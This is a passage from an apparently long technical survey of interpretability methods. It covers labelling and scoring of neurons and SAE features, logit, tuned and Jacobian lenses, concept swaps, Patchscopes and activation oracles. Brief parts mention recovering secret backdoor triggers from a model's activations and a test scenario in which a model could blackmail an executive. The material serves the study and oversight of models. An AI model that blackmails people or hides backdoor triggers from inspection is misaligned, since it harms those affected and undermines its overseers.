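1. Run the older model on a large body of text and record the neuron's activation at every token.
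2. Show a language model, the explainer, the passages with the strongest activations, and ask it what they have in common.
3. Give the resulting label to a language model that can't see the activations, the simulator, and ask it to predict the activation at each token of some passages on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A label's simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 if they are unrelated. In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 labels, well under 1% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. People also wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

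### Strong and moderate activations

A feature's strongest activations usually show the clearest pattern, but they are only a small part of what it responds to. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE feature whose strongest examples suggested the label "buffer", meaning something that separates or protects. The feature also responded to "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television heroine. The numbers below are invented to show how a score can fail to reveal these other responses.

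| Word | Activation | Prediction from the label "buffer" |
|---|---|---|
| "buffer" in "buffer zone" | 10 | 10 |
| "buffer" in "buffer solution" | 9 | 10 |
| "buffer" in "memory buffer" | 8 | 10 |
| "buff" in "film buff" | 4 | 0 |
| "buffs" in "history buffs" | 4 | 0 |
| "Buffy" | 4 | 0 |
| Three unrelated words | 0 each | 0 each |

If the test contains only the three strongest words and the three unrelated ones, the correlation is 0.99. Adding the moderate words lowers it only to 0.89, even though the label is wrong about all of them, because the largest activations dominate the correlation. The label has 100% precision (every word that fits it activates the feature) but only 50% recall (half the words that activate the feature fit it).

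In the real case, a language model used the label to judge whether passages would activate the feature and was right 74% of the time. When the explainer was given examples from the whole range of activations, its label covered the other words too, and accuracy rose to 93%. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports the same general pattern, in which labels written from the strongest examples tend to have higher precision than recall.

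A wider range of examples gave better labels on average, but it can also make a label worse. Another feature in the Paulo study responded most strongly to descriptions of food, often leftovers, and a label saying so was 89% accurate. When given examples from the whole range, the explainer wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession. That label was 54% accurate, and guessing would give 50%.

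For vision models, the best range depends on the type of image. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, scored labels by F1, which combines precision and recall. Guessing scored about 50% in their tests. For microscope images of tissue, labels from the most extreme examples scored 63.6%, while labels from examples drawn from above the 40th percentile scored 69.9%. Satellite images showed a similar gap, but for computer-generated faces the stronger examples worked better. Extreme examples work less well for real images partly because they are often oddities. For example, a feature for unusually pale tissue staining may be most active on an empty slide. Even correct labels can score below 100%. When Meissen and colleagues trained probes for known attributes of the faces, the correct labels scored only 88.2% because the probes made mistakes.

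### Scoring labels by the million

A single SAE can have over 100,000 features, so simulating them all takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues therefore replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions. An SAE feature is inactive at nearly every token, so the main thing to predict from a label is whether the feature is active at all.

In detection, a language model reads the label and several passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, each passage has some words marked, and the model predicts whether those words are the ones that activate the feature. For the label "positions in American football", marking "tight end" would be correct and marking "about" would not. The table gives the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer.

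| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | $676 |
| Detection | $588 |

Writing the labels costs even less, about $200 for a million features. In the main experiments, each label was tested on 100 passages that activated the feature, spread evenly over the range of activations, and 100 that did not. Typical accuracy was about 75%, compared with 51% for labels assigned at random. Fuzzing scores correlated somewhat better with human ratings of the labels than simulation scores did (rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.60).

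Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. One feature's label, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 90% on fuzzing but 43% on detection. The scorer could recognize a marked "is" as a linking verb, but the label gave too little information to predict which passages would activate the feature.

Both tests are easier than they should be because the non-activating passages are random. Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only when it means a financial institution. The label "the word bank" is too broad, but it will score well because hardly any random passage mentions a river bank. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate similar features instead, and cite work in which many labels did not distinguish between such features.

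A low score may mean that the label is bad or that the feature makes no sense to people. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate these possibilities with a test that needs no label. A person or a language model sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick out the one that does not. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The two researchers took the test on 56 features of a small language model and averaged 65%, or 78% when the four passages came from the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features. People can therefore recognize many features without a label, though two specialists are a small and unusual sample.

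In another version of the test, all five passages activated the same feature, but one did so at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time. If each feature meant only that one concept was present, the weak and strong examples should have looked alike. A single label for all strengths may therefore be too simple for many features.

### Describing what a feature does to the output

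A label based on activating texts doesn't describe how the model uses the feature. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops and might either make the next word start with a capital letter or help the model count sentences. The label "full stops" would be accurate in both cases.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, write labels from the output instead. They use two methods:

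- VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score. The explainer sees the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.
- TokenChange runs the model on 32 random prompts, with and without forcing the feature to a high value. The explainer sees the tokens whose scores changed most.

One feature was active in texts about business and financial competition, and it promoted the idea of war in the model's output. Together, these descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

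Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a label describes both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. For the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model under study continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

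Labels from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and labels from the output usually did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining the methods worked best overall, beating the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers judged the input and output labels similar for 41 of 100 sampled features. For 23, the labels described complementary parts of the feature, for another 23 the output label was more general, and for the remaining 13 the labels had no clear relation.

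The output methods can also label "dead" features, which the usual method can't label because they never activate in the reference texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the output labels and tokens of 1,850 such features. The prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9% of those in the feedforward layers. In most successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

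Output labels depend on the model's word list, so they may fail for features that represent, say, a token's position in the text. The output test is also noisy. Still, some features are much easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation but has no simple input description. Across the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more interpretable effects, so a poor score on activating texts is a reason to look at a feature's output before giving up on it.

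### Errors behind high scores

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked the best of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, sampling 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they collected sentences containing words that fit it and others with words that activated the neuron. Average precision was 64% and recall was 50%. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these labels, simulation scores barely correlated with F1 (−0.1).

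Both results can be right because the simulation score used only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top passages all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The error shows up only if a random passage contains "2001". If a share *p* of all passages do, the chance that at least one of the five does is

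1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*.

When *p* is 0.1%, this is about 0.5%. The label would almost always get a perfect score, even though half of what it claims is false. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by deliberately testing words the label covers, common or not.

Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test whether the neurons affect the model's answers as their labels imply. For example, if a neuron labeled "years" does represent years, swapping its activation between prompts should change how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They found little or no sign that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels.

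Huang and colleagues think a single neuron is probably the wrong thing to label, because a model can spread a concept over many neurons, and changing one of them may then have little effect. But labels helped only a little in choosing groups of neurons. A trained probe that combined 16 neurons with similar labels reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for one neuron without a probe. With 16 random neurons, the probe still reached 0.69, so most of its success didn't depend on the labels.

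This objection applies less to SAE features. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons, even on tests that covered the whole range of activations. But these tests mostly measured when a feature is active, so answering the causal objection requires separate evidence of the kind that Gur-Arieh and colleagues collected.

### Labels that change with the texts

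A label can also accurately summarize the texts a researcher used but fail on others. In a 2021 paper on the language model BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the paper for the point that descriptions of the same feature can be inconsistent across datasets.

The invented neuron that responded equally to French and to cooking shows how this can happen. In a collection of English recipes and English news, only the recipes activate it, so "cooking" looks like a perfect label. The label would be "French" if the collection were French and English news, because only the French texts would activate it. More examples from the same collection would make the wrong label look more certain. To find the mistake, a researcher has to look at a different collection or generate texts that neither collection contains.

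SAEs reduce this problem if they separate the two concepts, but the descriptions still depend on the texts used. In one SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never activated on a 10-million-token sample of web text. With texts closer to the model's training data, only 1% stayed inactive. Active features got similar scores with either collection, which is reassuring about the method in general but does not show that each feature got the same label both times.

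### Good labels for an untrained network

A high score is not by itself evidence of what a model has learned, because labels for an untrained model can score similarly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several versions of each model with random parameters, trained SAEs on both the original and random versions, and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 random features from each SAE. In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers.

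In a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token occurred. The fuzzing scores fell to about chance, so the scorer does not accept just anything. The other random models gave each token a fixed embedding. A random network may preserve this structure, or even make it sparser, so an SAE can find an entry that responds to one word. The label "the word return" could then be true of an entry in a network that has learned nothing.

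The trained and random models' features differed in a way the label scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's strongest activations spread across different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there were more abstract. In the random models, each feature's strongest activations mostly stayed on one or a few tokens.

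Other evidence suggests that trained and random models are easier to distinguish in some settings. Earlier work on one-layer transformers found clearly better label scores for trained models than for random ones. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for small random models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered meaningful structure considerably better from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that chess differs from language because many concepts in language have their own rare words, so the input already has a sparse structure that an SAE can find. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

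An average label score can show that labels predict when features are active. To show that training produced the features, researchers need to compare them with a random model's features, and preferably measure something besides the label score. Heap and colleagues' result is about this limit of the score, and they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf reach a similar view of evaluation as a whole. They count five kinds of test: predicting activations, checking which inputs activate the feature, checking its effects on the output, comparing the label with a known answer, and asking people. Most automatic tests are still correlational, and those scored by a language model may partly measure that model's own skill. Feldhus and Kopf call for more causal tests, tests on unusual texts, and a benchmark of components whose correct descriptions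 researchers agree on. They also suggest that explainers may favour simple labels, such as city names, over relations such as subject-verb agreement.

### Texts written to activate a direction

Searching a collection can only find texts that the collection contains. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) presented a language model that writes activating texts itself. They built this "maximally-activating example metamodel" (MAEM) from a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the model they wanted to study.

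The MAEM receives a direction **v**, which the software adds to its own activations at a placeholder token, and writes a short text. In a first stage of training, it learns to reproduce texts that led to a given activation or strongly activated a given SAE feature. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewards it for texts that activate the direction in the original model. The score of a text *x* is

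*s*(**v**, *x*) = maxₜ cos(**v**, **h**ₜ(*x*)),

where **h**ₜ(*x*) is the original model's activation at token *t*. The score is highest when some token's activation points in the same direction as **v**. Training needs no human labels, and anyone can check a text by running it through the original model.

On activations from new web pages, a single text from the MAEM reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80, and the best of 64 texts reached 0.87, after subtracting the average activation. The best match in a collection of 10 million tokens reached 0.60. The MAEM was trained only on English web text, but it also beat a search of the relevant collection in 12 of 21 other languages and subjects, including programming languages and mathematics.

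To test whether the texts reveal a direction's meaning, the researchers built directions for known concepts. They gave a language model eight texts and asked it to choose the right concept from ten. The methods they compared included a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in prose, and the J-lens, which turns them into lists of words.

| Method | Text concepts (334) | Persona behaviours (119) |
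|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| J-lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Search of 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |

The differences between the MAEM and the NLA were not statistically significant, though the MAEM's texts were only about a quarter as long. A harder task was to identify an unstated intermediate step in a factual question, such as "bear" in a question about the large mammal that rhymes with "chair". The NLA succeeded in 81.5% of cases and the MAEM in 50.0%.

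De Schamphelaere and colleagues also gave the MAEM directions from small modifications that made a model produce certain words after a secret trigger. Given the direction that detects the trigger, the MAEM named triggers such as "Norway" or "violin" in 69% of its texts, counting whichever sign of the direction worked better. It never named a trigger that was a three-digit code, so a direction that is readable in one respect may still leave out the detail an investigator needs.

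For SAE features, at least one of eight generated texts activated the feature in 89% of cases, and in 31% the best text activated it more strongly than anything in the 10-million-token collection. But labels written from the generated texts were worse than labels written from texts in the collection. They matched only 38% of the held-out passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for labels from the collection, though they also wrongly matched fewer passages that didn't. Like the "buffer" label, they were too narrow, because the reward favours the single strongest text and the examples therefore resemble one another. De Schamphelaere and colleagues propose adding a reward for variety, since picking the most varied of the existing texts did not make the labels as good as those from the collection.

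The method failed entirely on 6.5% of features, which were inactive on all 64 generated texts. It failed much more often on features of lists and tables than on features of topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that a direction alone may not contain enough information about the context in which such a feature activates. If so, verbalizers that describe a single direction should fail on the same features.

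## Reading activations in the model's own word list

The labels so far came from lists that people compiled or from a second language model. A language model also has its own word list, which VocabProj used to label single features. Researchers can read a whole activation the same way, by applying the unembedding matrix to it at an earlier layer.

### The logit lens

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 and called it the logit lens. A logit is a score before the model converts it into a probability. If **a** is the activation and **U** the unembedding matrix, the formula is

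logit lens(**a**) = softmax(**U** norm(**a**)).

Here, norm rescales the activation the same way the model does before its last step. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model has to complete "The color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". For simplicity, its activations have two entries and its vocabulary has three words. At a middle layer, the rescaled activation is (1.4, 0.2).

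| Word | Row of **U** | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | (1, 0) | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| red | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| general | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.17 |

The top word is "Mars", which the model needs on the way to its answer, "red".

In GPT-2, the top words usually changed gradually from layer to layer. Some early layers gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right part of speech or style, and the last ones approached the final prediction. After "model with 175", for example, the top word was "million" for some layers before it changed to a comma, the final prediction.

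This might not work, because a model could rotate its activations differently at every layer. The post gives two reasons why models tend not to. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and a common training penalty on large parameters favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both tend to keep neighbouring layers in similar coordinates, but neither guarantees it.

### What the tuned lens corrects

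Suppose an earlier layer of the invented model holds the same information turned by 90 degrees, as (−0.2, 1.4), and a later layer turns it back. At the earlier layer, the logit lens gives "general" a probability of 0.79 and "Mars" only 0.16, because it decodes the information in the wrong coordinates.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found such changes of coordinates in real models, and a second problem. The logit lens leaves out whatever later layers add to the activation, so it favours some words on every text unless these additions average zero. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

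The tuned lens corrects both problems with a matrix **A** and a list of constants **b** for each layer:

tuned lens(**a**) = logit lens(**Aa** + **b**).

In the example, **A** would turn the activation back by 90 degrees. Belrose and colleagues trained **A** and **b** to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones. Because the target was the model's own output and not the correct next token, training did not reward the lens for being right where the model was wrong. The trained lens predicted the model's output much better than the logit lens did, and the directions that most affected the lens also tended to affect the model.

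But predicting the output is a different task from translating an activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on a question about the colour of Mars. From 38% of the way through the model, the tuned lens showed the answer, "red", but missed "Mars". In the first third of the layers, its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from **b**, which is the same for every input and so contains no information about the particular activation.

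### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a correction that they calculate from the model's own layers instead of training it to predict the output. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds a direction for every token in four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer and a token position.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the activation there would change each number in the final layer's activation, at the same position and at every later one. The matrix of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
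3. Average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix **J** for the layer.
4. Multiply **U** by **J**. Each row of the result is the direction for one token.

In symbols, with **a**ₜ the activation at position *t* and **f**ₛ the final-layer activation at position *s*,

**J** = average of ∂**f**ₛ / ∂**a**ₜ over texts and over positions *s* ≥ *t*,

J-lens(**a**) = softmax(**U** norm(**Ja**)).

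If the later layers of the invented model only rotate the activation back by 90 degrees, **J** is that rotation. The direction for "Mars" at the earlier layer is then (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). Its dot product with (−0.2, 1.4) is 1.4, the same score "Mars" had before.

A high score means that, averaged over many contexts, the activation makes the model more likely to produce the word now or later, not just as the next token. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the next word is unlikely to be "basketball", but the model has already retrieved the fact that he plays basketball and can use it later. Most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens came from including effects on later tokens.

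Gurnee and colleagues showed the difference by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top J-lens word was "orange" across a range of layers. It switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write, only in the last few layers. Through most of the network, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but it was the most reliable at finding the intermediate concept on all six sets of prompts where that concept was known.

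Nanda thinks the Jacobian method has an advantage over the tuned lens because a trained fit picks up any correlation. If activations that represent Mars often lead to the word "red", the fit can map them directly to "red". A Jacobian describes the effect of a change too small to set off the processing that leads from Mars to "red", so it mostly carries over what the activation already contains.

By Stein's lemma, a function's average slope equals the slope of its best-fitting line if the inputs are normally distributed. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a similar result to connect the J-lens to the best linear readout, and describes how the two differ when activations are not normally distributed and layers are not linear. It also sorts the J-lens's predictions into tokens that will appear soon and concepts that are important in the context, so a single list may contain both.

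In Sonnet 4.5, the lists made sense from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, after which they mostly showed the next token. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the earlier layers held nothing readable or the lens failed there. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) found in *R-lens* that the lens caused at least part of the problem. They treated some nonlinear factors, such as the one that rescales activations, as constants when calculating the Jacobian, which keeps errors from building up across layers. In a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens in the smallest models they tested, but its advantage grew with model size.

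The J-lens may not work well on small models. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Nanda's group reproduced some of the original experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a much larger model, using only 25 texts to calculate **J**.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

A word can top the list without playing any part in the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this with interventions on questions that have an unstated step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then made a swap:

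1. Write the activation as *p***s** + *q***t** + **r**, where **s** is the direction for "spider", **t** is the direction for "ant", and **r** is at right angles to both.
2. Exchange the two amounts, which gives *q***s** + *p***t** + **r**.
3. Do this at every token position and let the model continue.

The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, with the new word chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along directions from the logit lens and tuned lens succeeded substantially less often.

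Swapping "spider" for "ant" started to work earlier in the model than swapping "8" for "6", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", and the "ant" direction a little of "6", so that the swap changes the answer directly, without any step about animals. If that were so, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. Nanda finds the evidence convincing, but adds that on some prompts in Qwen the two kinds of swap were about equally effective.

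A direction for a concept should also work when the question changes, which the experiment with Dallas and Oakland did not test. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. Across 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, 76 succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Of the 48 country swaps, 42 succeeded at normal strength, while no number-word swaps succeeded. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or its representations of them may not line up with the directions for number tokens.

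Whether the model uses a word also depends on the task. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |

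"Spanish" was among the top J-lens words in all three tasks, but continuing the passage did not depend on it.

### How much of an activation the words cover

A model has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so one can usually write any activation exactly as a weighted sum of J-lens directions, in many different ways. Such a sum does not show that the activation is readable. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all weighted sums that use only a small number of J-lens directions, typically no more than 25, with non-negative weights. SpLiCE restricted its translations of CLIP embeddings in a similar way. The readable part of an activation is the point in the J-space nearest to it.

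This part never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained, but it can still have a large effect on the model's answers. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers found a direction for the unstated concept without using the J-lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. They split each direction into its J-space part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of cases. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers kept the J-space part from changing in response.

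Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to be routine text processing. Excluding features that only promote the next token, at most about 15% of SAE features lined up with a few J-lens directions. The rest included features for the loop variable in code and for the first digit of a page range in a citation. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. When they did this over the widest range of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

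Some of the omitted part matters, and it can conflict with the words. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose in the J-lens list, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely responded. In another case, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, while "past" stayed far down the list. Someone who read only the words would get the programming language wrong in the first case and miss the tense in the second.

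### What single tokens leave out

Many concepts have no token of their own. When Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive, the J-lens showed "black", because "blackmail" takes more than one token. For "photosynthesis" it showed "phot". A phrase such as "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two entries that the reader has to combine. The list also doesn't show how words are related, even if "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear in it.

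Whole words can be ambiguous too. "Fictional" may appear because the model represents its situation as made up, or because the text is about novels. Several words on the list can also reflect a single concept. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" at the start of a list of animals, the J-lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". After a few animals, it showed nearly all the animals on an 80-word list, including those the model had not yet read. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the category, which the lens could show only as individual members. At some positions, they could not make sense of the top words.

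The available words affect the translation, as with other fixed lists. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese phrases as single tokens. Nanda's group found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" often appeared when the type of text was unclear, as in crossword clues or a first line of verse. Suppressing them seemed to make the model worse at inferring the context. Nanda suspects that other models represent something similar but have no single token for it. These results are preliminary. Nanda recommends the J-lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them, since it will miss some concepts and show others that are not there.

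### Reading whole phrases

Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" would not give a direction for "black hole", because the sum would be the same for "hole black". Gurnee and colleagues tried two other ways to handle longer expressions. Their template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude writes passages that the word would naturally complete. The researchers average the activations just before the word would appear, then correct for what all such activations have in common. Swapping the direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and it can find only words on its list. Their oracle lens can produce phrases outside a fixed list, but it requires training two additional models.

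Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid both the list and the extra training. Their Concept Lens uses the J-lens for clues and has the model itself suggest phrases:

1. Take tokens from different parts of the J-lens list as possible first tokens of a phrase.
2. Give the model the original prompt and have it complete each token into a concept, such as "black" into "black hole".
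3. In a separate prompt, ask the model to remember one candidate, and follow this with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." Average the activations over that sentence and subtract their usual values. What remains is the candidate's direction.
4. Convert the direction to the layer under study, and rank phrases and single tokens together by how closely their directions match the original activation.

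The sentence about Paris is the same for every candidate, so differences between the directions must come from the candidates. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light (an event horizon). The J-lens ranked "black" eighth, and the Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first.

To check the directions against a known answer, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens and split each into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". They derived a direction from the two pieces and looked for the closest match among the J-lens directions of the 500 whole words. The closest match was the right word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Using only the first piece, or the average of the two, found the right word at most 66.8% of the time.

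They then tested the whole method on 2,400 prompts that hinted at a multi-token concept without naming it. The table gives averages over five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A concept counts as found if it reached the top ten at any middle layer.

| Method | Concept among the candidates | Concept found | Found when added to the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
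| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

The template lens did poorly mainly because its list lacked most of the concepts, even after being enlarged to 38,400 entries for this test. The Concept Lens also fails mostly because the right phrase is not among its candidates. When the phrase is included, it usually ranks high.

The second step shows the model the original prompt, so the model could infer the hidden concept from the prompt instead of completing a clue from the activation. The ranking step guards against this because it does not take into account how likely the model was to suggest each phrase. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and replaced only the activation with one from a paired prompt, the ranking shifted towards the other prompt's concept.

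They also swapped concepts, as Gurnee and colleagues had done with single words. Swaps using directions from the J-lens version moved the new concept's answer into the model's top ten and the original answer out of it in 40% of trials on average, compared with 5% for the template lens and 1% for random directions. This is a looser standard than changing the model's first choice. Results ranged from 16% for Qwen 3.6 27B to 59% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some swaps may have failed even if the method works, because a model can answer a question without representing the intermediate concept the researchers had in mind.

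## Training a language model to put activations into prose

Unlike a list of tokens, a sentence can show how concepts are related. Researchers first turned activations into sentences by inserting the activations into a prompt for an ordinary language model. Later they trained models for the task, which is difficult because nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) work around this by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

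### Inserting an activation into a prompt

Language models can repeat or summarize a message in their prompt. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used this ability by putting an activation where the message would be:

1. Run the model on a text and record one activation.
2. Give the same model a second prompt, which consists of a placeholder and a request to repeat or summarize the message.
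3. At an early layer, overwrite the placeholder's activation with the recorded one.
4. Let the model write its answer.

This method requires no training, but the model tends to keep writing beyond what the activation contains. If it answers "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained only "Mount Everest", and the rest may be a natural continuation. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate how much the inserted activation raises the probability of each word, given the words before it. In a hypothetical example, the activation might raise the probability of "Everest" by 0.89, from 0.01 to 0.90, but that of "attraction" by only 0.05, from 0.65 to 0.70.

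The method was tested on descriptions of a simulated world, with questions about which of two states an object was in. The answers were right 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, about as good as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version, in which the activation can go into any prompt, at any layer, and even into a different model. The logit lens is the special case that moves an activation straight to the last layer. In one experiment, the prompt that received the activation listed a few names with short descriptions and ended with a placeholder. The researchers replaced the placeholder's activation with the activation at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", taken from successive layers of Vicuna 13B.

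| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

The descriptions suggest that the model starts with "Wales" and combines it with earlier words layer by layer. The logit lens rarely shows anything clear this early in a model.

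Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared their method with linear probes on 12 kinds of fact, such as a company's chief executive or a country's currency. Their method did significantly better on six. For chief executives, it was right 48% of the time, compared with 5% for the probe. But the scoring favoured their method, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in 20 tokens of generated text when the activation was inserted at at least one layer.

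A correct answer also doesn't show that the activation contained the fact. If researchers insert the activation for "United States" after "The largest city in", the model's later layers can supply "New York City" themselves. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of those later layers.

### Training on questions with known answers

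A language model that hasn't been trained for this task has never received activations from its own later layers in place of a word, so it may misinterpret them. Training could fix this, but it requires examples with correct answers. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) made such examples by putting an instruction, such as a personality to adopt, before an ordinary message and recording the model's activations. A GPT model then wrote questions and answers about the instruction, and they trained a copy of the original model to answer the questions from the activations. If the recorded activations come only from the message, the copy has to answer from the instruction's effect on them.

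The training data covered a narrow range of questions, so *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) added two other kinds of data. One consists of yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive. The other asks for the 1 to 20 tokens just before or after those whose activations were recorded, which needs no labels because any text contains the answers. The full set had about a million examples. Training an oracle took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

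An activation oracle receives a question with one placeholder for each activation. If **h** is the placeholder's own activation at an early layer and **v** the activation the question is about, the software replaces **h** with

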